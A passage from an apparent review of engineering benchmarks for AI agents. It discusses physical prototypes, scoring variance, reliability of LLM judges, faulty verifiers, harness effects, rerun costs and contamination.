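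Maintenance also gets little attention. Buildrix has a category for fault detection and another that includes retrofits, but its eight pilot projects fall in neither. PLE includes a review of a tank's shell thickness, which is close to a maintenance engineer's work. Zhang and colleagues inject faults into the models that agents build for SimuVerity, but this tests how the models respond, and the agent never has to work out why someone else's machine has stopped. In manufacturing, only 16 of the 306 EngiWorld tasks that Gao and colleagues ran involve planning how to machine a part, and the parts are never machined.

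Eremenko's second criterion for engineering AGI, that an agent can work on an unfamiliar kind of product, is harder to test. Zhang and colleagues took some of their reference systems from public examples, and EngiWorld's tasks also come from public sources, so the models may have seen similar ones in training. Writing new tasks helps only a little if they still involve familiar products such as drones. A better test would pair a familiar product with an invented one that obeys the same equations. For example, the agent could size a domestic heat pump, and then a machine that uses the same cycle for a purpose no textbook describes. The drop in score between the two would roughly measure how much the agent depends on familiarity.

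### Designs that people have built

None of the benchmarks includes physical tests, partly because of the cost. *EmbedAgent* (2025), a benchmark for small computers like those in appliances, tests designs in a simulator and notes that real hardware would take far more time and money. Most of the evidence about physical products therefore comes from demonstrations.

Anthropic's speakerphone, voice-assistant hub and virtual pet are among the most relevant examples, because a general language model designed them. About a year earlier, Anthropic had worked with the circuit-board company Diode Computers to train Claude on much simpler jobs, such as reading a chip's datasheet and working out which other parts the chip needs. Models at that time couldn't reliably lay out a board. The three prototypes needed no changes to their circuitry, which is impressive if most boards designed by people need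 revision.

That comparison comes from Quilter, a company that makes board-design software. VentureBeat reports that Quilter's AI designed a Linux computer with 843 parts, and that the computer booted. The design is larger than a virtual pet's, but it is weak evidence about eAGI agents, because Quilter's system isn't a language model and couldn't do written work such as a memo. The system treats layout as a game in which it places components and routes the connections between them, and it gets feedback on electrical, thermal and manufacturing constraints.

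Jet engines are a harder test, because a mistake can be dangerous. The News International's *Can AI design jet engine?* (2026) reports that 31 undergraduates at MIT spent four weeks designing, building and firing small jet engines with AI as their main design partner. MIT News' *Can AI build a jet engine?* (2026) says the organisers wanted to know whether AI could shorten the cycle of designing, building and testing. The exercise included physical testing and teamwork, which are missing from the benchmarks. But a working engine is the result of both the students' and the AI's work, so measuring how much the AI contributed would require a comparison with similar teams working without it.

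In other projects, agents have taken designs to the point where a factory could take over. In *From Prompt to Prototype* (2026), an agent designed an antenna for satellite navigation, along with its amplifier and circuit board, and produced a complete set of fabrication files. It wrote scripts for three professional programs, much as EngiWorld's command-line agents do. TechSpot's *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* describes an agent that turned a 219-word specification into a processor layout. When the article appeared, the processor had run only in simulation and its layout relied on an academic model of a manufacturing process, so the result doesn't show that the chip would work.

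These cases show that AI can contribute to working products, but not how often it does. Even three successes from designs chosen at random would be weak evidence of a high success rate, because an agent whose designs work only 40% of the time would still succeed on all three about 6% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of an agent's designs work, an evaluator would need to choose 29 designs before testing any of them, and all 29 would have to work.

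Building the designs might be affordable for small circuit boards. The evaluator should build designs that passed in simulation and a few that failed. If some of the failed designs work when built, the simulator is rejecting good designs, and the benchmark scores that depend on it are too low.

### Many small tasks or a few large ones

A large number of tasks doesn't guarantee breadth. Han and colleagues count 1,920 physical engineering tasks in DrafterBench, a civil engineering test, more than twenty times as many as in PLE. But every task is a revision to a single drawing, so an agent could score 100% without being able to size a beam.

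A varied set of small tasks is most informative when an agent fails. An agent that can't calculate how far a shelf sags can't be trusted to design a shelf, and the evaluator knows exactly which skill is missing. Success is weaker evidence, because an agent may have the separate skills and still be unable to combine them. Llama 4 did well on the two structured levels of EngiBench, but Llama 4 Maverick, a model from the same family, scored below 7% on PLE.

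Large tasks, by contrast, test many steps together, so the score alone won't show where an agent failed. An agent that delivers a correct bond memo must have got every step right, but one that gets the subtotal wrong may have made a mistake at any step. PLE's rubrics help a little because they award separate marks for separate facts.

Large tasks also cover less of engineering for the same money. PLE's 44 engineer-written tasks share 12 sets of project files, so an agent that misunderstands one project could fail three or four tasks for the same reason. In Buildrix, a single project accounts for an eighth of the average score. Large tasks also vary in length. Claude Opus 5.5 spent an average of 63 minutes on a PLE task, while agents finished a Buildrix project in about nine minutes.

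A firm that wants help with calculations can therefore learn a good deal from a broad set of small tasks in its own field. To hand over whole projects, it needs evidence from whole projects, preferably similar to its own, because an agent's success at routing pipes in an equipment hall is weak evidence that it can design a gearbox.

Evaluators could learn more by running both kinds of test on the same assignment. For the bond assignment, they could separately ask the agent to read the length of one pipe, price one line of the estimate and pick the current revision of a drawing. If the agent passed all of these but still got the memo wrong, the problem would be in coordinating the work. If it misread the pipe in both tests, better planning wouldn't fix that error.

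## How reliable are the scores?

On PLE, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 50.6% and GPT-6 Astra 48.3%. A firm choosing between them would want to know whether the gap would remain if the test were repeated. Four things could change it. The agents might do better or worse on another run, another marker might give different marks, some of the tasks or verifiers might be faulty, and a different set of tasks might suit one agent better. Even if none of these would change the scores, the test might measure something other than engineering ability.

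### The same agent on another run

Language models choose their words partly at random, so an agent may solve a task on Monday and fail it on Tuesday. To measure this, *Toward Engineering AGI* gave each model three attempts at every EngDesign task and calculated

R = N_all / N_any

where N_all is the number of tasks the model passed on all three attempts and N_any the number it passed at least once. The most consistent model, o1, had a ratio of 0.62, and Gemini 2.0 Flash had 0.20. (The paper's list of settings names Gemini 1.5 Pro as the model behind the second figure, so it may belong to the older model.)

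A model with an independent 50% chance of passing each attempt at every task would pass all three attempts on 12.5% of tasks and at least one on 87.5%, a ratio of 0.14. A ratio of 0.62 would require a chance of about 85% per attempt on the tasks the model can do at all, and a ratio of 0.20 would require about 57%.

The ratio depends heavily on the number of attempts. With ten attempts instead of three, the ratio for the model with an 85% chance of passing would fall from 0.62 to 0.20. The ratio also doesn't measure how many tasks a model can pass, so a model that always passed one task and always failed the other 100 would get a perfect 1. Gemini 2.0 Flash passed so rarely that its ratio is based on at most about 30 tasks.

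In PLE, the average score changes little between runs. Han and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5.5 three times under each of seven harnesses, and the standard deviation of its average score was between 0.3 and 1.8 points. Under the best harness, the three averages were 52.0%, 49.3% and 50.6%. But on a single task, the best and worst of the three runs differed by 15.4 points on average, and by at least 30 points in 105 of 595 cases.

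These two findings are consistent. A range of 15.4 points over three runs implies a standard deviation of roughly 9 points for one task, and averaging over 85 tasks divides that by about 9, to roughly 1 point. The average is steady because good and bad luck cancel out across tasks, but a firm with only one job for the agent still faces the full variation of a single task.

SimuVerity shows how a single run could mislead. Zhang and colleagues report these scores for the two best agents:

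| Agent | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.3 | 41.1 | 43.2 | 42.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 39.4 | 42.9 | 42.9 | 41.7 |

The first run alone would have put Claude Opus 4.8 five points ahead, and the second would have put GPT-5.5 ahead by almost two.

Scores on software benchmarks also vary from run to run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at 500 programming tasks. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. They warn that a reported improvement of two or three points may be noise. An engineering benchmark with 100 pass-or-fail tasks would have about twice as much of this noise, because its score is averaged over fewer tasks.

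EngiWorld's published results come from one run per task. The models in third, fourth and fifth place are within 0.4 points of each other, which is little more than one task out of 306, so their order is not reliable evidence of which model is better.

Chance can affect scores more on long tasks, because one early mistake may block everything that follows. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one attempt at an expense claim and 0.10 on another. A Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70, while a third model scored 0.10 every time.

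In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 15 models released over 24 months on general-assistant and customer-service tasks, with five runs per task. Accuracy rose considerably, but their combined measure of reliability improved only slightly. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Neither set of tasks involves engineering, so the trend may be different for engineering agents.

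### Changing the marker

Claude Opus 5.5 marks the rubric items in PLE for every model, including itself. To see how much this matters, Han and colleagues had language models mark 1,159 of its runs again:

| Judge | Agreement with Claude Opus 5.5's second marking | Change in the re-marked scores |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, first marking | 98.7% | None |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.8% | +3.3 points |
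| Gemini 4 Argon | 95.5% | +1.3 points |

Some of this agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if two judges passed the same shares of items at random. κ was 0.90 for both of the other judges, so the judges agreed far more than chance would explain. This value implies that random marking would have produced agreement of a little under 60%.

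An engineer-written task has about 21 rubric items. Even with 98.7% agreement, a second marking by the same judge would change the mark on at least one item in about a quarter of deliverables, assuming the changes are independent. Most of these changes would move the score by only a few points.

The judges also seem to give their own work higher marks. When Gemini 4 Argon took over marking the 44 engineer-written tasks, its score rose by 3.6 points, while Claude Opus 5.5's rose by 1.3. The 2.3-point difference combines any bias the two judges have towards their own work, and the experiment can't separate one judge's bias from the other's. Over all 85 tasks, the difference is about 1.2 points, far too little to close the seven-point gap between these two models. It could matter more in the comparison with GPT-6 Astra, which trails by only 2.3 points overall, but no GPT model served as a judge.

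Agreement between judges shows that they interpret the rubric in the same way, but the rubric itself may be wrong. If the engineer who wrote the bond task had mispriced a pipe, every judge would fail the correct memo. Similar models may also overlook the same errors, as the four judges in EngTrace did when they missed most of the misstated rules. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) similarly points out that a program that marks agents' work always gives the same work the same score, even when it measures the wrong thing.

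Judges are also less reliable on some criteria than others. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) reports that one verifier was wrong on 17.0% of criteria about visual presentation and, on another set of tasks, on 20.0% of criteria about whether linked data matched across a deliverable. Criteria about linked data are common in engineering, where, for example, a cable size has to be the same in the drawing, the schedule and the calculation.

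Comparing the marker with human experts is a stronger check. For SimuVerity, Zhang and colleagues asked two engineers to rate 30 of Claude Opus 4.8's Simulink models from 1 to 5. The engineers hadn't helped design the evaluator, didn't see its scores and didn't discuss their ratings. Their ratings matched on 21 models, differed by one point on seven and differed by two points on two.

The rank correlation between the evaluator's scores and the engineers' average rating was 0.94, where 1 means the same order. The two engineers' ratings correlated at 0.87 with each other. Some of the agreement was easy to achieve, because 12 of the 30 models scored zero. Among the other 18, the correlation was still 0.88.

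The correlation is good evidence that SimuVerity ranks models sensibly. It is weaker evidence that the scores themselves are accurate, since halving every score would leave the correlation unchanged. The engineers also looked at results from the same simulator as the evaluator, so both could have missed something important that the simulator left out.

### Faulty tasks and verifiers

More runs won't help if the verifier is wrong. Suppose an agent produces a good design with probability p, and the verifier rejects a share r of good designs and accepts a share a of bad ones. The agent's expected score is

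p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a

If the verifier rejects 5% of correct answers and accepts 15% of wrong ones, an agent that is right 60% of the time scores 63%, which is close to its true rate. But an agent that is right 10% of the time scores 23%, more than double its true rate. The verifier's errors therefore shrink the gap between the two agents from 50 percentage points to 40.

*EnvOS* (2026) cites a 2025 review of agent benchmarks in which faulty tasks and scoring rules shifted scores by up to 100% in relative terms, enough to make a score of 20% look like 40%.

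Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, looked for faulty verifiers in Agents' Last Exam, a broad test of professional work that includes some engineering. An AI agent read the code of 82 verifiers and looked for wrong solutions they would accept or right ones they would reject. A second agent tried to refute each suspected fault, and the researchers then ran the remaining examples where they could. They confirmed faults in 27 of the 82 tasks. Of all the suspected faults the second agent could not refute, 91 would make a verifier too lenient and 29 too strict.

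One verifier accepted a medical survival analysis in which random numbers had replaced the patients' survival times. It searched the analysis script for five patterns of text, and a single line of unused code could contain all five. Another verifier, for a simulation of magnetism, didn't check any of the quantities that physics requires to stay constant.

Testing a verifier with obviously bad submissions won't expose most faults like these. Zhang, Bai and colleagues also tested the verifiers of 146 customer-service tasks with near-misses, which are correct solutions with one step removed or one value slightly changed. On 33 tasks, the verifier accepted at least one near-miss, although it rejected an agent that did nothing. These 33 verifiers rejected only 53% of the near-misses on average.

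The faulty submissions in EngiWorld's audit were all obvious, so the audit wouldn't have found this kind of weakness. For the bookshelf, a suitable near-miss is the 24 mm plank, which fails only because of its own weight. The evaluator should also try a thinner plank with a third support, which differs from the reference design but should pass.

Language-model judges can have trouble with near-misses too. One judge in the *Veritas* audit had instructions to accept numbers within 5% of the right answer. Across 500 tasks, it rejected values that were 4% off on 100 tasks and accepted values that were 6% off on 40. It also changed its verdict on 72 tasks when it received the same answer twice. A program should check whether numbers are within the tolerance instead.

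Verifiers that are too strict make agents look worse than they are. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) examined failures in OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, and found that in 14.0% of these failures the agent had reached a valid solution that the verifier didn't recognise. One task was impossible because it required the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery.

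A few of the 129 EngiWorld tasks on which every model scored zero may have similar problems. Gao and colleagues had to make repairs before all 96 reference solutions in their audit passed. Evaluators could have an engineer attempt a sample of the 129 tasks from the brief alone to find out which are hard and which are broken.

### Choosing a different set of tasks

Even with perfect marking, an agent might have scored higher or lower on another 85 tasks of the same kind. This sampling error depends on how much the agent's scores vary from task to task. If their standard deviation is 30 points, the standard error of the average is 30/√85, or 3.3 points, and the 95% interval extends about twice that far, or 6 points, either side of the average. Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 50.6%, could then easily have scored anywhere from 44% to 57%.

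The assumed spread of 30 points is realistic. Zhang and colleagues calculated an interval of 37.0 to 48.7 for Claude Opus 4.8 on SimuVerity's 101 tasks, which implies almost exactly that spread.

Running each task more times would barely narrow the interval for PLE. With three runs per task, chance differences between runs account for only about 3% of the variation in task scores, and nearly all the rest comes from differences between the tasks. The interval should probably be wider, because scores on tasks that share project files may be correlated.

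If scores of 50.6% and 48.3% each have an uncertainty of 6.4 points and are independent, the uncertainty of their difference is √2 times as large, or about 9 points. The 2.3-point gap is well within that, so it doesn't show that the two really differ.

When two agents do the same tasks, treating their scores as independent wastes information. Suppose one agent scores 20, 50 and 90 on three tasks, and another scores 15, 46 and 84. The averages are uncertain because the tasks vary in difficulty, but the first agent scored 4 to 6 points higher on every task. A paired comparison uses these differences, which removes the variation caused by tasks that are hard or easy for both agents.

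Pairing helps more when the agents have similar strengths. In SimuVerity, it reduces the uncertainty in the gap between the top two agents from about 8.7 points to 6.7. The measured gap is 1.1 points, with an interval from −5.8 to 7.7. If pairing helped as much in PLE, the uncertainty would fall from 9 points to about 7, still three times the 2.3-point gap. PLE would need roughly 800 tasks to distinguish a gap of that size from chance.

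PLE doesn't show which of these two agents is better. If Han and colleagues published both agents' scores on every task, anyone could check this with a paired comparison and see whether the lead comes from many tasks or just a few. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes one system that led another by 0.054 on a group of tasks, with a single task contributing an advantage of 0.300.

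Larger differences are easier to establish. Zhang and colleagues used paired comparisons to sort SimuVerity's six agents into four tiers. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 share the top tier, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max share the second, and the other two agents have a tier each. Tiers would represent most of these results more accurately than a ranking from first to last.

### Does a reliable score measure engineering ability?

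A test is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Scores can be consistent without being valid. For example, a marker who scored designs by file size would give the same marks every time, but those marks would be useless for judging the designs.

Making a test more reliable can reduce its validity. The easiest way to get consistent scores is to specify every requirement, file name and column heading, but then the test no longer shows whether an agent can work out what a client needs.

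SimuVerity's comparison with expert ratings is some evidence of validity. Evaluators could get more evidence by giving the same tasks to new graduates, engineers with five years of experience and engineers with twenty. If scores didn't rise with experience, the test would probably be measuring something other than engineering skill, such as familiarity with the file format. None of the main engineering benchmarks reports such a comparison.

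It would also help to vary details of a task that shouldn't affect the result. When Rabanser and colleagues reworded instructions without changing their meaning, many models' success rates fell. Most of these models still performed well when a tool failed or returned its data in a different format. If an agent can size a beam for "a floor carrying 3 kilonewtons per square metre" but not for "a floor load of 3 kPa", which is the same load, its score depends partly on the evaluator's wording.

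The most direct evidence that PLE scores are reliable would come from comparing them with agents' performance on real work. A firm could give several agents the same month's worth of jobs and record how many hours its engineers spent correcting each one. If the agents that scored highest on PLE also needed the least correction, the firm would have good reason to trust the next model's PLE score.

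### How consistent does an employer need an agent to be?

Whether an agent is reliable enough to use depends on whether a person checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably could help a person who reviews its work, but should not be left to work alone.

Suppose an agent gets 90% of a firm's calculations right, and a checking engineer catches 80% of the wrong ones. Then 2% of the calculations go out with an error. A firm that issues 500 a year would send out ten wrong ones. To cut that to one in 1,000 with the same checker, the agent would have to be right 99.5% of the time.

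An agent that passed all 85 tasks in a benchmark could still have a true failure rate as high as 3.5%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.5% would take about 600 tasks without a failure. Benchmarks of this kind are far too small to verify the most demanding safety standards. Rabanser and colleagues cite one that requires the probability of a dangerous failure to be below 1 in 100,000, which would take about 300,000 trials without a failure to show. For safety-critical work, firms will therefore have to rely on independent checks of each design as well as on the agent's record.

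The pattern of failures matters as much as the rate. Two agents could both average 50%, one because it always gets cable schedules right and pump selections wrong, and the other because it has a 50% chance of success on every task. A firm could safely give the first agent all its cable schedules but would have to check everything the second one did. Publishing the results of repeated runs on each task would help firms tell the two apart.

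An agent could also make checking easier by indicating when it is likely to be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish calibration from discrimination. A calibrated agent is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. An agent discriminates well if it reports higher confidence when it is right than when it is wrong. An agent that gets half its work right and always reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a checker find the errors. Recent models had become better calibrated, while discrimination had improved on the customer-service tasks but not noticeably on the general-assistant ones.

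An employer also needs the agent to stop when its evidence is bad. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) sets analytical tasks in which some results are invalid and the agent shouldn't act on them. When agents reached such results, they used the invalid evidence in their reports an estimated 47% of the time. In an engineering firm, an agent might size a beam from a simulation that never converged, and a checker who saw only the final report might not notice.

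## Could another team reproduce the results?

Suppose a university group wants to check that Claude Opus 5.5 really averages 50.6% on PLE. It needs the tasks with their project files, the graders, the same versions of the model and the harness, and enough money to run them. It couldn't repeat the whole test, because Han and colleagues plan to release only 29 of the 85 tasks. The other large benchmarks present different obstacles:

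| What a rerun needs | EngDesign | SimuVerity | EngiWorld | PLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks and graders | 67 tasks fully open, 34 dependent on licensed software | Public | No release announced in the paper | 29 tasks promised, 56 private |
| Engineering software | MATLAB, Cadence or similar for 34 tasks | MATLAB and Simulink R2025a for every task | 26 programs, 11 of them commercial | None listed beyond tools for documents, spreadsheets and code |
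| Harness | None; the model answers in a fixed form | Claude Code 2.1.238 or Codex 0.149.0 | The team's own, built on OSWorld | Eight, with version numbers |
| Limit on each run | One response | None; the agent decides when to stop | 100 to 300 turns and five hours | Six hours |
| Runs per task | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The eAGI proposal isn't in the table because it has no full question bank and no scores to reproduce. Two teams that followed its procedure would write different questions and get different results.

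EngiBench is much easier to rerun because Zhou and colleagues have put its code and data on GitHub. A second team would still need its own reviewers for the open-ended problems, where people adjusted the marks. Frontier-Eng also has a public repository. Its scores depend on the best design an agent finds within a fixed number of attempts, so a rerun that allowed more attempts would be a different test.

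### Software that costs money

*Multi Modal Community Quest for Open Data* (2025), a conference paper on Simulink research, uses the term "reproduction paywalls" for costs researchers must meet before they can repeat a study. EngDesign avoids part of this problem with an open version made up of the 67 tasks that need no licensed software.

The open version includes all ten robotics tasks but only seven of the 18 control tasks and none of the five analogue circuit tasks, which no model passed. If the open tasks were as hard as the licensed ones in the same field, o3 would average about 35% on the open version and 33% on the full set. The average would hardly change, but a team using the open version couldn't test whether newer models can design analogue circuits.

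It is also not entirely clear which tasks are open. The conference version of *Toward Engineering AGI* gives the split as 67 and 34, while its project page gives it as 53 and 48. Anyone who reports a score on the open version should list the tasks used.

SimuVerity needs MATLAB throughout. Many universities already have a licence, so this may be a smaller obstacle for them than for an independent researcher. MATLAB also comes with worked example models, and Zhang and colleagues based some of their tasks on public examples. They therefore deleted the example folders, cut off the agents' internet access, and stored the reference models and scoring scripts where the agents couldn't reach them. A team that installed the right version of MATLAB but left the examples in place might get higher scores because its agents copied from them.

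EngiWorld needs the most software. Gao and colleagues used 11 commercial applications, including SolidWorks, ANSYS, Revit, Altium Designer and the Learning Edition of Abaqus. They list the version of each program, which helps, but a new customer might have trouble getting Altium Designer 17, which is several releases old. The team runs each task from a saved copy of a virtual machine with the programs installed. Sharing those copies would be the easiest way to reproduce the set-up, but the commercial licences probably forbid it.

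EngiWorld's comparison between prescribed and free routes produced one of its most interesting results, and all four prescribed programs cost nothing to use. If Gao and colleagues released just those tasks and their verifiers, other teams could check the result without buying a licence.

### The same model in seven harnesses

A team with the right tasks and software could still get a different score by using another harness. Han and colleagues measured this by running 12 of their 14 models in the same seven harnesses. These are the scores, in percent, for four of the models:

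| Harness | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 4 Argon | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antigravity | 48.4 | 42.6 | 41.7 | 26.4 |
| Claude Code | 50.6 | 40.8 | 43.2 | 28.2 |
| Codex | 49.3 | 38.8 | 40.3 | 27.6 |
| Hermes | 48.6 | 39.6 | 41.1 | 17.8 |
| OpenCode | 47.4 | 39.8 | 38.4 | 26.0 |
| OpenHands | 49.9 | 41.9 | 31.1 | 27.6 |
| Pi | 47.3 | 40.4 | 40.2 | 26.9 |

Claude Opus 5.5's scores range from 47.3% to 50.6%. Across the 12 models, the gap between a model's scores with its best and worst harnesses ranges from 0.7 to 12.1 points, with a median of 3.0. Llama 4 Maverick has the smallest gap, but it never scored above 1%, so its gap is weak evidence about the effect of harnesses.

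Gemini 4 Argon has the largest gap, and more than half of it comes from OpenHands. Without that harness, the gap would be 4.8 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash has a similar problem with Hermes. These low scores probably reflect incompatibilities between particular models and harnesses, since OpenHands gave Claude Opus 5.5 its second-highest score and Hermes was the best harness for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A team that used only OpenHands would conclude that Gemini 4 Argon was 11 points worse than Claude Opus 5, while a team that used only Claude Code would find it 2 points better.

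Han and colleagues conclude that the model matters far more than the harness. This is true across all 14 models, whose best scores differ by 50 points. But the best scores of the top five differ by only 8 points, so a typical harness effect of 3 points can change their order.

Reporting each model's best harness also favours models that were tried in several. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 50.6% in the best of its seven harnesses, while GPT-6 Astra scored 48.3% in Codex, the only one it was tried in. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 49.3% in Codex, which reduces its lead from 2.3 points to 1.0.

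Smaller settings inside a harness can matter too. EngiWorld's harness shows the agent only its most recent 15 turns. When Gao and colleagues cut this to 10 on a set of 100 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's score barely changed, but Kimi K3's rose from 20.1 to 26.2. Some of that difference may be chance. But Kimi K3 came sixth in the main results, two points behind third place, so a different setting might have moved it up.

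The largest effect comes from the tools that connect an agent to its engineering software. Zhang and colleagues normally let agents send commands to a live MATLAB session. When Claude Opus 4.8 lost this connection and had to run MATLAB in batches, its average score on ten tasks it had done well on fell from 78 to 18. Choosing those tasks probably exaggerates the drop, but a team that left out the connection would clearly not be measuring the same thing as the original evaluation.

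Harnesses also change quickly. SimuVerity's results come from Claude Code 2.1.238 and PLE's from 2.1.296. A later team can install an old version if it knows the number, but it can't run a commercial model that the provider has withdrawn. A withdrawal would affect PLE's grading as well as its agents. Claude Opus 5.5 marks all 44 engineer-written tasks and some written parts of 12 others, so without it nobody could mark about two thirds of the benchmark in the original way. Han and colleagues measured how scores change under two other judges, which gives a later team some idea of how to adjust.

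### What a rerun costs

Model charges alone can put a full rerun beyond a small research group:

| Rerun | Runs | Cost per run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLE, Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 255 | $17.18 | $4,381 |
| PLE, Claude Opus 5.5 in Codex | 255 | $35.15 | $8,963 |
| PLE, GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 255 | $9.15 | $2,333 |
| EngiWorld, Claude Opus 5 | 306 | $18.78 | $5,747 |
| EngiWorld, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 306 | $0.80 | $245 |

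The PLE totals cover 85 tasks with three runs each. Claude Opus 5.5 cost twice as much in Codex as in Claude Code and scored slightly lower, so the harness affected the cost more than the score. At an average of 63 minutes per run, the Claude Code configuration takes about 268 hours of agent time, or 11 days if the runs are done one after another.

The EngiWorld totals cover one run on each of the 306 tasks that Gao and colleagues used. Running Claude Opus 5 on all 1,301 tasks would cost about $24,400 at the same average cost per task, or about $22,100 after allowing for the full set's smaller share of expensive cross-software tasks. Repeating the published comparison of seven models would cost about $13,500, or about $40,000 with three runs per task. These figures exclude software licences and virtual machines.

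Much of the cost comes from failed runs, which took 1.7 to 4.0 times as many turns as successful runs in every type of EngiWorld task except the open-environment ones. Screen tasks cost about $29 each with Claude Opus 5, compared with $9 for command-line tasks.

A partial rerun can be much cheaper. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash nearly matched Claude Opus 5 on EngiWorld's 158 command-line tasks and cost $0.54 per task. A team that already had the tasks and software could check DeepSeek's result for about $85. The model's weights are public, so the team could also keep a copy and repeat the test years later.

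Teams could save even more by publishing the files their agents delivered. Anyone could then mark the same files again without paying for new runs. This would expose mistakes in the marking, though it wouldn't show whether the agents would do as well a second time. Zhang and colleagues have gone part of the way by publishing the scores from every run and the scripts that combine them, so readers can check the averages.

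### Should evaluators publish their tasks?

Publishing tasks and graders lets other people find errors in them. Researchers found faults in 27 of 82 verifiers from Agents' Last Exam because they could read the code. But once a task is public, it may end up in the training data of later models, which is called contamination. Those models may then pass by remembering a solution they couldn't have worked out.

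Some contamination can occur before a benchmark exists. EngDesign's contributors drew on open resources, and the references in *Toward Engineering AGI* include university course projects and an online tutorial on building a Tetris game in hardware. Models may have been trained on those pages, but that doesn't guarantee success. Every model failed every task in analogue circuit design, even though the references include projects from a course on that subject.

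SimuVerity's test conditions were hidden from the agents during the original runs, but the public repository now contains the scenarios, the scoring code and the reference models or instructions for importing them. This makes the published results unusually easy to check. However, a model released in 2027 may have been trained on the scenarios, so comparing its score with Claude Opus 4.8's would be risky.

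As a compromise, Han and colleagues will release 29 PLE tasks with their graders and harness, and use the other 56 for a competition in which they run agents that developers submit. If they also publish their scores for each of the 29 tasks, another team could rerun those tasks and compare results. Chance differences between runs would explain a gap of up to about 3 points in the average score, but a larger gap would suggest that the two set-ups differed.

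The private tasks can help detect contamination. Suppose a future model scores 75% on the public tasks and 55% on the private ones, although earlier models did about equally well on both. The most likely explanation would be that it had trained on the public tasks. If the split is random, the gap between a single model's two scores would have to be about 13 points to rule out chance with reasonable confidence, so the method would catch only serious contamination.

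Keeping tasks private has drawbacks. Outsiders can't check the 56 private graders for errors. The text of each task also reaches the model's provider whenever an agent attempts it, so the tasks stay private only if providers don't train on that traffic. And Han and colleagues work at Google, whose Gemini models compete on the benchmark. The results show no sign of favouritism, since Claude and GPT models finished ahead of Gemini, but other developers might have more confidence in a competition run by an independent organisation.

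### Keeping a test useful as models improve

Even if nobody leaks a benchmark, it eventually becomes saturated, meaning the best models score so high that it can no longer distinguish between them. Contamination and saturation both involve rising scores, so evaluators need new tasks of the same kind to tell whether models have improved or have just seen the test.

Freezing the grader is a partial remedy. SimuVerity and Frontier-Eng mark every agent with a fixed set of programs, so a rise in scores can't come from a change in the rules. PLE freezes the programs that grade its co-authored tasks, but the parts that Claude Opus 5.5 judges could get different marks if another model replaced it. Freezing a grader also preserves any errors in it. If evaluators correct a grader, they should give it a new version number and re-mark the old files with it, which is another reason to keep those files.

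Evaluators can also change the test conditions without changing the task. SimuVerity is well suited to this because each task has a working reference system. For the electric axle, experts could write a new pattern of acceleration and braking, run the reference system on it to see how a good design responds, and keep the pattern private for a year.

A third option is to generate variants of the task, as EngiBench does by changing the wording and numbers of its problems. This can work for design tasks too. The stirred tank described earlier had a time constant of 10 minutes, and any Kp from 9 to 20 met its three requirements. A variant could set the time constant to 15 minutes and require settling within 10 minutes, a final error of at most 8% and a peak signal of at most 18. Kp would then have to be between 11.5 and 18. An agent that reused a remembered answer of 10 from the original would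 fail, because its error would be 9.1%.

The generator has to check that each variant has a solution. If a variant required an error of at most 4% and a peak signal of at most 20, no proportional controller would pass, because the error limit requires a Kp of at least 24, which would push the peak signal above 20. A controller with an integral term could still meet both limits, so the variant would be solvable but harder than the original. Scores on the two versions wouldn't be comparable unless the evaluator measured the difference in difficulty.

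Variants of a whole assignment are harder to make. Changing the length of one pipe in PLE's surety-bond task could affect the drainage drawings, the cost estimate and the report on water levels. An engineer would have to confirm that the only contradictions left were the intended ones. Keeping some of these tasks private may take less work than generating new versions.
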